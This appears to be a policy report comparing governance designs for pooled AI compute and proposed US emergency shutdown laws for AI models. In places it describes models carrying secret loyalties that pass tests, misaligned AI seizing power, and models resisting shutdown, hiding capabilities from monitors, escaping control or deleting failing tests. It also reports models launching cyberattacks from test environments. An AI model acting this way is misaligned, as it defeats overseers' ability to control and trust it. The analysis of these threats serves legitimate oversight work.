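The 2026 proposal for an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) would cover both AI training and use. It takes its structure from the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg created in 1951 to put their coal and steel industries under common rules. That precedent appeals partly because the Community was set up quickly. The French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, announced the plan in May 1950, and the institutions were working by August 1952, although the countries had recently been at war.

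The Community had a nine-member executive, the High Authority, which took decisions by majority and could not accept instructions from any government. Its decisions bound companies directly. The more important ones needed approval from a council of ministers. This usually required a majority of the six governments, including at least one that produced a fifth or more of the Community's coal and steel by value, which in practice meant France or West Germany. The four smaller producers therefore could not approve a decision by themselves, but no single government had a general veto. A parliamentary assembly could dismiss the whole High Authority with a two-thirds majority. Mines and steelworks stayed where they were, under their existing owners.

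The treaty also allowed the High Authority to impose production quotas, with the council's assent, if demand collapsed and it saw a "manifest crisis". It asked for this assent in 1959, when unsold coal was piling up, but the governments refused. The European Commission, which had taken over the High Authority's work in 1967, asked again in 1980, this time for steel. The governments agreed, and the emergency quotas lasted almost eight years, until 1988. Even a strong executive thus needed the governments' consent to use this emergency power.

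The IOCCR would go further than the Community by concentrating most frontier compute in a few secure sites, starting with existing large data centres. AI research that used more than a certain amount of compute could take place only there. Member states would appoint the leaders for fixed terms. At first the organisation would use its models mainly to develop safe AI and to improve defences, for instance against cyberattacks. Later, members would get more computing time of their own to run approved models, with quotas that took account of population and need. Such a formula would benefit India and leave the United States with a smaller share than it has now.

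More severe penalties would need the agreement of more members. A small share of the members could restrict a country's access to the most advanced models, but cutting its general computing supply would require a broader majority. Shutting down machines, however, might require only a minority. The proposal gives 30 per cent as an example of the share of members that could trigger remote off-switches, although it allows for a higher threshold, possibly above half. A large enough minority could also pause AI progress against the wishes of the organisation's leaders.

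With 30 members and a threshold of 30 per cent, nine countries could switch off a cluster that the other 21 wanted to keep running. This makes it more likely that a harmless model is stopped, which a country that depended on the shared machines for its hospitals or banks would have good reason to fear. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, one of two governments can veto a halt to a training run, which makes it more likely that a dangerous model continues.

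The proposal's last safeguard is to build data centres in remote places, so that a state could destroy them with missiles and kill few people. This is meant to protect members if someone captures the organisation, but it also gives the final decision to countries with long-range weapons, regardless of the voting rules.

### Votes in proportion to use: Intelsat

The designs discussed so far either treat large and small contributors alike or let the largest decide. Intelsat, the consortium that built the first worldwide system of communications satellites, used an arrangement between the two. Researchers at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, have proposed it as a model for an international AI project because its members shared an expensive technology with commercial and strategic value. CERN, by contrast, does basic science and has no customers.

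The United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded Intelsat in August 1964. Each country named a telecommunications operator to invest on its behalf, and the operators voted in proportion to their investments. Comsat, the American company, started with 61 per cent and also managed the system. An important decision needed the votes of the largest investor plus at least another 12.5 percentage points, or an equally large total without it. The other operators together held only 39 per cent, so Comsat could block any important decision but could not make one alone.

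Permanent agreements replaced this arrangement in 1973 and tied investment to use. An operator with 5 per cent of the system's traffic had to provide 5 per cent of the capital, and received 5 per cent of the returns and roughly 5 per cent of the votes on the board. Most domestic traffic did not count towards votes. Intelsat recalculated the shares regularly, so a country that used the satellites more had to invest more and gained influence. Small investors could combine their shares to obtain a board seat.

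Two rules protected the smaller members. No board member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, and the board divided any excess equally among the others. An important decision needed the support of either at least four members who together held two thirds of the votes, or all but three members, however few votes they held.

Suppose that an AI consortium used these rules but counted compute instead of satellite traffic. Epoch AI puts the United States' share of compute at 72 per cent and China's at about 10. The cap would cut the American vote to 40 per cent. On a board of 27, the excess would give each of the other 26 members about 1.2 percentage points, bringing China to about 11 per cent. The United States would need another 27 points to pass a decision, more than China could supply. It could block almost any decision, because the other members would together have only 60 per cent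 and could overrule it only if at least 24 of the 27 members agreed.

The formula works well for deciding who pays for the next satellite or data centre. It is less suitable for shutting down a dangerous model in an emergency, a case Intelsat's board never had to deal with. Such a model is most likely to run in the country with the most machines, which also has the most power to prevent a shutdown.

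Intelsat did not have a real monopoly either. A member had to consult the others before using a separate international system, to avoid causing Intelsat significant economic harm, but their findings did not bind it. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. In 1984 President Reagan decided that competing satellite systems were in the American national interest, and the private company PanAmSat launched its first satellite in 1988. Comsat's share had meanwhile fallen as other countries used the system more, and was about a fifth in the 1990s.

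Intelsat provided a worldwide service for almost four decades, but its members lost their reason to own a system together as undersea fibre-optic cables and private satellites took more of the traffic. In July 2001 they turned it into a private company and kept a small treaty organisation to make sure that the company continued to serve poorer and more remote countries. Private equity firms bought the company in 2005, and it filed for bankruptcy protection in 2020 with heavy debts. SES, a satellite operator in Luxembourg, completed its purchase of Intelsat in July 2025. Members of an AI consortium could lose their reason to stay together much sooner if better training methods let them build comparable models on their own.

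Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* compares an international project with one run by the US government alone. The international project would place tighter limits on any one country's power, have greater legitimacy and offer a better chance of a formal agreement to share benefits. Combining several countries' resources might also produce a larger lead over competitors, and so more time for safety. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* focuses on a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. It tentatively ranks an international project as the best feasible option, despite doubts about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power.

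### What the Genesis Mission joins together

The United States has begun to connect domestic computing resources under a single department. On 24 November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up scientific research with AI. The department runs 17 national laboratories, some of which have the world's fastest supercomputers. Under the order, the department must link these machines with scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories in one system called the American Science and Security Platform. The department had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to demonstrate a first version on at least one scientific problem.

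In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Under the agreements, the companies cooperate with the department but keep their data centres. The department has its own computers and data, and the companies add models, equipment and expertise.

These public machines are small by industry standards. Two months earlier the department had announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Even if each chip counts as three H100s, Solstice would have less than a fifth of the compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

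The Secretary of Energy is responsible for the Genesis Mission, and its decisions are not put to a vote. The president's science adviser coordinates the work of other departments. The order that created the mission does not restrict private AI development, and it gives no one the power to stop a model that a company runs on its own machines. The mission shows how a government can assemble a shared computing system within a few months when it already owns the core of that system. An international agency would start without any machines, and its members would have to agree on a budget before it could order some.

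### The designs compared

| Design | Compute and its owner | Votes | Results go to | Forbidden outside | Emergency powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Own facility; companies keep their chips | Not specified | All members | Training above 10²⁴ operations | Can abort its own training runs |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Could rent from developers | Not specified | Members, especially underserved countries | Nothing | Not specified |
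| CERN for AI | Shared sites; companies may keep their chips | Left open | The whole world, in smaller versions | Left open | Left open |
| Allied partnership | New clusters in the United States | US government decides, allies consulted | Users in participating countries | No ban, but newest chips go to the partnership | No separate procedure; probably a US decision |
| US–China draft agreement | Declared sites; owners may keep their chips | United States and China, each with a veto | No joint models; existing ones stay in use | Training above 10²⁴ operations, some research | 30-day rule changes, pauses in training |
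| IOCCR | A few sites under its control | Executive decides; share of members needed varies | Members, by quota | Research above a compute threshold | Cuts in access, off-switches, pauses |
| Intelsat, from 1973 | Satellites owned jointly | By use, with a 40% cap | Members and other users | Nothing, but a duty to consult | None |
| Genesis Mission | Public machines; companies keep theirs | None; Secretary of Energy responsible | Researchers and partners | Nothing | None over private models |

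Three of the AI designs, MAGIC, the Frontier AI Collaborative and the CERN for AI, leave emergency decisions largely unspecified. In Belfield's partnership, the general rule that Washington decides would also apply in emergencies. The IOCCR proposal covers the widest range of emergencies, but its members would have to vote before anyone cut off a country or used the off-switches. Only Scher and colleagues name an official who may act before any vote. This official, the Director-General, may act on thresholds and definitions but has no power to switch off a particular model that is already running.

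## Whether one agency would make AI safer or more dangerous

Supporters of a single agency expect it to stop developers racing each other, give guards and inspectors one place to watch, halt dangerous work in time and spread the benefits. Critics fear what a small group could do with the combined computing power. The most detailed comparison, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), considers a merger of all Western AGI developers. Forethought calls the overall effect very unclear and tentatively guesses that a merger would do more harm than good. Some of its arguments would not apply to an agency that controlled the chips but left the developers separate.

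### Fewer developers and less racing

A company may see the danger of moving too fast and keep going because a competitor will not slow down. Sharma and Monalisa's *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* takes this argument from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in protest. A merger would remove the competitor, but it would be worthwhile only if competition weakens safety more than it improves it, and if ordinary regulation could not achieve the same result.

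Forethought doubts that competition makes AI more dangerous, or that one agency is the way to limit it. It argues that competitors scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. It adds that a government could restrain several companies by law, and that teams inside one agency might still race each other.

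Having only one developer could also make it less likely that a model escapes human control. If each of five developers had an independent 5 per cent chance of building such a model, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 23 per cent. A single developer would lower this to 5 per cent, but only if it trained no more models than one company does now. With five companies' chips, it might train many more. Companies also use similar methods, so their risks are not independent, and a merger would reduce the overall risk by less than these figures suggest.

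A merged American project would still be racing China. Forethought reasons that pooling compute might extend the American lead, which would give the United States more time to pause. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the five leading American developers together used about 3.6 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, so pooling would provide a one-time gain equal to about ten months of growth.

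China could respond by pooling its own chips. Suppose American companies would reach some dangerous capability in 24 months and Chinese ones in 30. If pooling brought the American date forward to month 20, the agency would have a ten-month lead to use for safety work. If China then pooled its chips and reached the capability in month 24, the lead would be four months, two fewer than the companies had at the start. Forethought adds that bureaucracy could slow a merged project, and that China might also try to slow it, for example by blockading Taiwan.

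### One place to guard

One agency would need one security system instead of five, and it could use the government's protection. Inspectors would have fewer sites to visit. Some weak points increase with the number of projects, but others, such as staff and buildings, increase with total size, so a very large agency could be harder to guard than several companies. Forethought expects a single project's model weights to be harder to steal but more tempting. It therefore thinks a merger would do more to protect the weights from weaker attackers than from China, which has the means and the motive to keep trying.

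A thief who broke into a merged project would take the best model in the West and everything the former competitors had learned, whereas a theft from one of several separate companies would expose only that company. The security case for a merger therefore depends on whether the government could protect several companies as well as it could protect one project. Forethought sees no reason in principle why it couldn't, but admits that its researchers are not security experts.

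Government supervision does not rule out accidents either. Anton Leicht points out in *Locked Down* that Anthropic's models launched cyberattacks from inside the test environments of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

### Time to stop and a share of the benefits

A single agency could halt all frontier training within its reach with one decision, but that helps only if the agency is willing to do so. Forethought warns that pausing might be politically harder for a project founded to beat China, even if it had a larger lead.

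A government could also slow development without a merger. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation of all American frontier companies, with outside evaluators permanently embedded in them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that only large, established companies could afford to comply. More than 1,300 people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter organised by AI company employees, which asks the US government to support an international slowdown. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* argues that this could leave a few companies writing the rules meant to restrain them. Both objections would apply more strongly to a merger, because it would leave newcomers no place at the frontier.

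Some writers want public ownership for the sake of the benefits. Schneier's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. According to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), which opposes the plan, the government would also get board seats and the power to block decisions.

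These plans assume that the public must control the companies to share in their earnings, but a public fund could share those earnings without any power over anyone's chips. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) describes an arrangement in which governments hold small, non-voting stakes and such a fund spends the returns on computing, retraining or payments to citizens.

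Forethought argues that competition spreads benefits by itself, because companies gain by selling better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices. An agency without competitors could withhold its best models. But competition does less for countries that cannot pay, which are the ones Ho and colleagues' Collaborative is meant to serve.

### How a small group could use the pool to take power

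An agency that kept its best models to itself could also endanger the government that set it up. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state. Its summary explains that even dictators now depend on other people, because armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants. A coup fails if enough of these people refuse to cooperate.

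Advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- The heads of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty, so that military robots, for example, would pass their tests and later obey the plotters.
- Senior officials could keep for themselves models that surpass any human expert in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and cyberattacks, and use them to gain power until they could stage a coup.

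Davidson and colleagues consider the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials the people most likely to plot a coup. An agency would bring all of them close to the same machines. Davidson distinguishes three kinds of plot in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin: a military coup, a private group that builds its own armed force, and an elected leader who uses AI to dismantle checks and balances. If one agency held the chips, a private group would struggle to build its force, but an elected leader's plot would be easier because there would be only one institution to capture.

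Forethought's analysis gives three reasons why a merger would make capture easier. No competitor would have the expertise and the motive to expose a secret loyalty. The project would not have to sell its best models to keep up with competitors. It would also work more closely with the government, because a president can give one project more attention than five. Designers could add checks and balances, but Forethought asks what would make a project respect them once it had become so powerful. An agency may lose nothing by breaking its own rules, unlike a company that stops selling its best products and loses customers to its competitors.

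Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties, wider access to frontier models and stronger oversight of AI projects. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. A single agency could follow this last recommendation only if separate teams inside it built separate models. Otherwise one hidden fault could reach every ministry that used the agency's model.

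No coup of this kind has happened, so these arguments rest on reasoning about what would become possible with AI that can do the work of soldiers, officials and top experts. A reply in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* adds that a coup attempt could also let misaligned AI, whose goals differ from those its developers intended, take power for itself. The plotters would have to trust AI systems to carry out the coup and could not easily use people to supervise them. If that is right, plotters who used the agency for a coup could cause the loss of control it was created to prevent.

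How someone weighs these dangers depends partly on how likely they think an AI takeover is. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. If a merger cut this risk by a tenth but added three percentage points to the risk of dictatorship, someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent would see it fall by only one point, less than the added risk of dictatorship. At an estimate of 50 per cent, it would fall by five points, so the merger would be worth it if both outcomes were equally bad.

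### Rivals as a check, and the spread of secrecy

Competition among AI companies can also limit what a government does. When the United States forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, it lifted the order within three weeks. Michael Aaron Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while other companies offered comparable models. Anthropic had also agreed to further safeguards, so competition may not have been the main reason the order was lifted. If Cody is right, a single agency would have made the order easier to keep in force, whether the shutdown was necessary or arbitrary.

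Outsiders can check an agency only if they know what it is doing. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can choose to show the US government their most capable models before release. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the threshold for inclusion is classified, and argues that decisions about access are moving out of open politics. The order came without any merger of companies, so national-security control alone can spread secrecy. Leicht explains that secrecy tends to grow because, once information is classified, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to act, and outsiders cannot test that argument.

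### Ball's objections to nationalisation

Dean Ball, the main staff author of the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, announced in 2026 that he was joining OpenAI. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he calls a government monopoly on frontier AI a threat to civil liberties under any president. He sees society as a system for processing information, in which millions of people work out how to handle each new capability. In his view, a few officials deciding for everyone would know less than those millions, and their mistakes would affect everyone at once.

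Ball's main example is a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using its model to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or control fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Trump administration accepted these terms in 2025, then changed its mind and declared the company a supply chain risk. In Persuasion's *The Meaning of Anthropic vs the Pentagon*, Ball writes that the military probably should not agree to such terms, but that policy should come from laws, not improvised executive pressure. According to TBPN Digest (2026), he said the government should have cancelled the deal and chosen another supplier. If one agency ran the only frontier laboratory, the Pentagon would have no other supplier, and no company could refuse its demands.

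Ball also objects on economic grounds, arguing in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that nobody will build $100 billion data centres to serve the hundred or so companies that Washington allows to use a model. This applies to private investors. Governments could pay for the data centres themselves, but they would then have to cover costs that customers now help to meet.

As a safeguard, Ball wants AI to spread so widely that every bank, university and industry has a reason to resist confiscation. He concedes that the government could probably commandeer compute under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government put its own orders first, but he does not expect it to do so. His new employer has an interest in avoiding nationalisation, although he made his case about the Pentagon in March, before he joined. He also sees danger in private power, and told Wiblin that he worried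 about imbalances if AI companies became worth $50 trillion.

### Leicht's case for spreading state control

Leicht shares many of Ball's fears but expects the opponents of state control to lose. Governments have taken charge of powerful technologies before, from tanks to supercomputers. They failed to contain encryption software in the "Crypto Wars", but AI is easier to control because it depends on large data centres and constant investment. When officials ask whether someone could steal a model or get round its safeguards, companies can only answer that it is unlikely. After each incident, officials impose new restrictions and later withdraw only some of them. The state could then use the best models to watch other developers and keep its lead.

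Forethought rejects the claim that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the income and both cover their costs. Governments can also achieve their aims through contracts. Leicht predicts state control, which does not require a single project, so Leicht and Forethought could both be right.

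Leicht thinks control is coming, so he wants to divide it. He argues that civilian agencies should share the work with the intelligence services, Congress should soon pass a law limiting what the president can do alone, and independent evaluators should test models and have some authority of their own. He also wants protection for whistleblowers and an accident investigator with the power to demand evidence. Outside evaluators already have some standing, since two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the Hugging Face incident.

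The evaluators' independence is open to question. The American Conservative points out that a co-founder of one of METR's funders now works at Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Leicht admits that a government determined to ignore these limits could do so. His plan is for officials who would rather not run AI policy and would accept a workable alternative.

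### Dividing the agency's functions

Leicht's idea can also apply inside an agency. Forethought suggests that a central project could do only the main stage of training and the safety tests, then share models nearly as capable as its best with private companies to adapt and sell. Alternatively, several developers could continue developing AI but would need a central body's approval to train significantly more capable models. A fuller division would give ownership, operation, security and authorisation to different bodies.

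| Function | Possible holder | What the division makes harder | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A fund belonging to the member states | Use of the machines by whoever runs them to enrich themselves | The owner may not know what is running |
| Operation | Companies under contract | A secret project by the owner | Staff could disguise a job |
| Security | A separate protective service | Theft of weights by the operator | The guards control everyone's access |
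| Authorisation | A licensing body with outside evaluators | Approval of a model by its own developer | Evaluators need honest data from the operator |

American nuclear policy is a partial precedent. From 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission owned nuclear plants and materials, while companies and universities ran many of its sites. An article on OODA Loop, a technology and security site, treats the Commission as a warning against nationalisation. The Commission's most relevant failing was that it both promoted nuclear power and licensed the reactors. In 1974 Congress gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to another agency.

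Dividing control among four bodies reduces the danger of a coup only if the bodies are independent. If one president can dismiss all four heads, a plotter who controls the president controls all four bodies. Whoever runs security could also shut out the evaluators or copy a model unnoticed, unless another body kept its own record of every entry and every job. *Control Plane* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who expects a joint venture of laboratories, cloud companies and government in which intelligence agencies would at least run security.

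Dividing control among four organisations works best against self-interested decisions and secrecy, because more people would have to cooperate to hide something. It does little about theft or the race with China, and it may make theft easier because all four organisations need staff with access. It also does not prevent a shared mistake, since every evaluator could miss the same fault.

How much the delay matters depends on whether the bodies are approving a training run or an emergency stop. If three bodies had to approve a training run one after another and each took a day, a 90-day run would finish three days late, or about 3 per cent. If the same three had to approve an emergency stop in turn and each took two hours, a dangerous model would keep running for six hours. A body might also be unreachable. If each had a 95 per cent chance of answering, independently of the others, all three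 would answer in about 86 per cent of emergencies.

A better rule would require all three bodies to consent before a model starts but let any one of them stop it. At least one would answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and it could act without waiting for the others. This rule would also produce more false alarms. If each body wrongly stopped a model once a year, users would face three mistaken shutdowns a year instead of one. A mistaken stop does little harm during training but could disrupt essential services during use, so letting each body stop a model alone is easier to justify for training.

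## How an AI emergency would be defined and who could declare it

An emergency authority can let one official stop a model before anyone else has agreed, so the wording of the law that creates it matters a great deal. By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed several such laws, but Congress had passed none. The European Commission has been able to restrict general-purpose models since August 2026, under a procedure designed for ordinary enforcement. No one has a dedicated power to declare a global AI emergency.

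### The parts of an emergency authority

A law that creates an emergency authority has to settle seven points:

- Trigger: what has to happen, or threaten to happen, before anyone may use the power.
- Evidence: how sure the decision-maker has to be.
- Decision-maker: who declares the emergency, and whom they must consult first.
- Order: what they may demand, from slower service to a complete shutdown.
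- Target: who has to obey, such as the developer, a cloud company or a customer.
- Duration: how long the order lasts if nobody renews it.
- Ending: who can lift or overturn the order, and on what grounds.

The definition of an emergency, the power to declare one and the time limit on emergency orders depend on each other. Letting an official act within an hour does little good if an emergency is defined by a number of deaths, because the order would come only after people had died. A broad definition is less worrying if every order expires within days.

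### The proposals and the rules in force

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on 23 July. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

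Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on the same day. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version, which did not have Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text was still unpublished ten days later. The clauses discussed below come from the July version.

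Two further proposals appeared in November and December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a government licence before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare both with the revised FRONTIER Act and consider the SAFE draft the strongest. All three proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

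Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, has a blueprint called *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations on 18 November that include emergency shutdown orders.

| Text | Trigger | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
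|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control, concealment, resistance to shutdown or serious harm | Secretary of Homeland Security | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Introduced, under revision |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model, which needs approval | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Unacceptable danger | Secretary of Commerce | Discussion draft |
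| Anthropic's draft | Imminent threat of mass harm | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Not introduced |
| ARI's blueprint | Present or imminent severe harm | Senior officials named in law, then a court | Proposal |
| California's recommendations | An emergency | The state | Awaiting legislation |
| EU AI Act | Breach of the rules or a systemic risk | European Commission | In force |

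Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but the president can veto what they pass.

The state laws already in force deal with disclosure. According to Tam's *United States*, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. A New York law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

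Even so, the US government already stops models. ARI writes that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which do not depend on any definition of an AI emergency. The bills would give the government a power it lacks, but most would also make officials state their reasons and follow a procedure.

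### Harm that has happened and harm that might

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind is unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds require no harm and occur when a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hides a capability or action from a monitoring system, or escapes control.

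The bill's definition of lost control is very broad, covering any case in which a model, outside testing, pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A coding model that deletes a failing test instead of repairing the program arguably fits. Developers often see faults like this, and the bill's main safeguard against officials treating them as emergencies is its requirement that an order be proportionate.

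However, the trigger applies only after something has gone wrong. If evaluators found that a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, but it had not yet done so, Homeland Security would have no incident to act on.

The trigger in the FRONTIER Act is an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Because the definition covers future harm, the dangerous but so far harmless model in the previous example could qualify.

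The FRONTIER Act sets higher thresholds for harm than the Kill Switch Act, but they cover harm that might happen, so officials could act before anyone is injured. The bill also defines "imminent" broadly, as a "present or impending" risk, and a model can pose a present risk of harm that is years away. A court might read the word more narrowly.

Anthropic's draft uses almost the same figures and covers threats from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. ARI's blueprint refers only to severe harm. The EU AI Act refers to systemic risk without giving a number of victims. This risk includes reasonably foreseeable damage to public health, safety or fundamental rights that can spread widely.

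Each law also defines which models it covers. The FRONTIER Act uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, while the Kill Switch Act covers models whose training would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. If an hour on an H100 costs $2, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours. At the 40 per cent utilisation of the earlier example, each chip-hour yields about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, for a total of about 7 × 10²⁵, slightly below the FRONTIER threshold. If the price fell to $1, $100 million would buy 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, and a developer could train a larger model without coming under the Kill Switch Act.

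Homeland Security would have to update its definitions every year and could broaden or narrow them. The July FRONTIER text lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it. This spares smaller companies but prevents officials from extending the law to smaller training runs as methods improve.

### How sure officials must be

Suppose that stopping a widely used model for a day costs its customers $100 million, and that failing to stop it in a real emergency causes $10 billion in damage. If a stop would prevent all the damage, it is worthwhile on average once the chance of a real emergency exceeds 1 per cent. A judge who wanted proof that an emergency was more likely than not would wait until the chance exceeded 50 per cent.

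A law can avoid this problem by requiring officials to prove only that the risk exists. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to show a foreseeable and material risk that 50 people will die, not that the deaths are probable. The bill gives no figure for "material", so the Secretary might be able to act on a 1 per cent chance, but that decision could be disputed in court.

A final order requires more evidence than a provisional one, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. A final order needs a written finding, and if the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary has to justify the order. The Kill Switch Act also requires a determination, but it sets no standard of proof. Congress receives a report, but the Secretary does not have to publish the reasons.

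ARI would have courts require "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm. In American administrative law, the phrase usually means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept a conclusion, and that standard can be met even when the conclusion is less than 50 per cent likely to be true. If courts kept that meaning, an official could win with a well-documented but uncertain case.

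### An official or a judge

Most American proposals give the first decision to a cabinet member. The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. This arrangement draws on technical staff and intelligence, but it also means reaching two more offices before acting, even at night. The FRONTIER Act names only the Secretary of Commerce.

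Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could only ask for a suspension, and a judge of the federal district court in Washington would decide. The draft bars every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The News International points out that Anthropic would be one of the companies the law regulates.

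A judge can protect against an arbitrary or political order, and American judges can issue temporary orders within hours. But the judge would depend on experts from the government and the company, and would hear the case when both knew least. ARI would keep the judge but let the official stop the model first and then go to court within 72 hours.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published another outline on 30 November. It includes independent safety tests and government authority to block models that fail them, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The outline seems to go further than the October draft, but it leaves open whether an official or a judge would use the authority.

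The decision-maker also needs someone to report the danger. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both rely on independent evaluators, who would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the government. The SAFE draft would have government evaluators working inside the companies, so the government could learn of a risk sooner. MONITOR also relies on independent evaluators, but because it requires a licence, developers would have to go to the regulator before a release.

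Two of the proposals could also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress also passed the Kill Switch Act, a company could challenge a Homeland Security order by arguing that only Commerce may act against such a risk.

### What an order can require, and how it ends

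The AI Kill Switch Act offers the widest choice of measures. Homeland Security could order a company to stop running a model, cut off all users or block a single account. Its rules could also prepare companies for milder steps, such as slowing the model down, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, warn users where possible and confirm that it had obeyed. Officials would check its compliance by audit or inspection.

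The list does not include stopping a training run, although the wording might allow it. The FRONTIER Act expressly covers development and internal use as well as release, and ARI would add recalling a model already in service. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

California's recommendations combine the emergency power with permanent limits. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* lists shutdown orders, kill switches that a company's own AI cannot disable, continuing oversight by independent evaluators and a cap on the compute companies may give AI systems doing AI research. Hashim and colleagues describe a similar idea in the SAFE draft, which would let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) limit how fast a company's models improve. Such limits might prevent some emergencies, but they are ordinary regulation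 and don't require anyone to declare an emergency.

The time limits differ greatly:

- The Kill Switch Act sets none. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and the Secretary has five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. The order stays in force meanwhile. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.
- Under the July FRONTIER text, a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90. If the second follows directly on the first, a model could be out of service for 135 days before the Secretary needed a fresh finding. The Secretary has to lift the order earlier if the danger passes or the developer meets the conditions in it.
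- ARI's emergency orders lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them. An order then continues while the court considers it, but only for a fixed period.
- The EU AI Act gives the Commission's measures no fixed end date.

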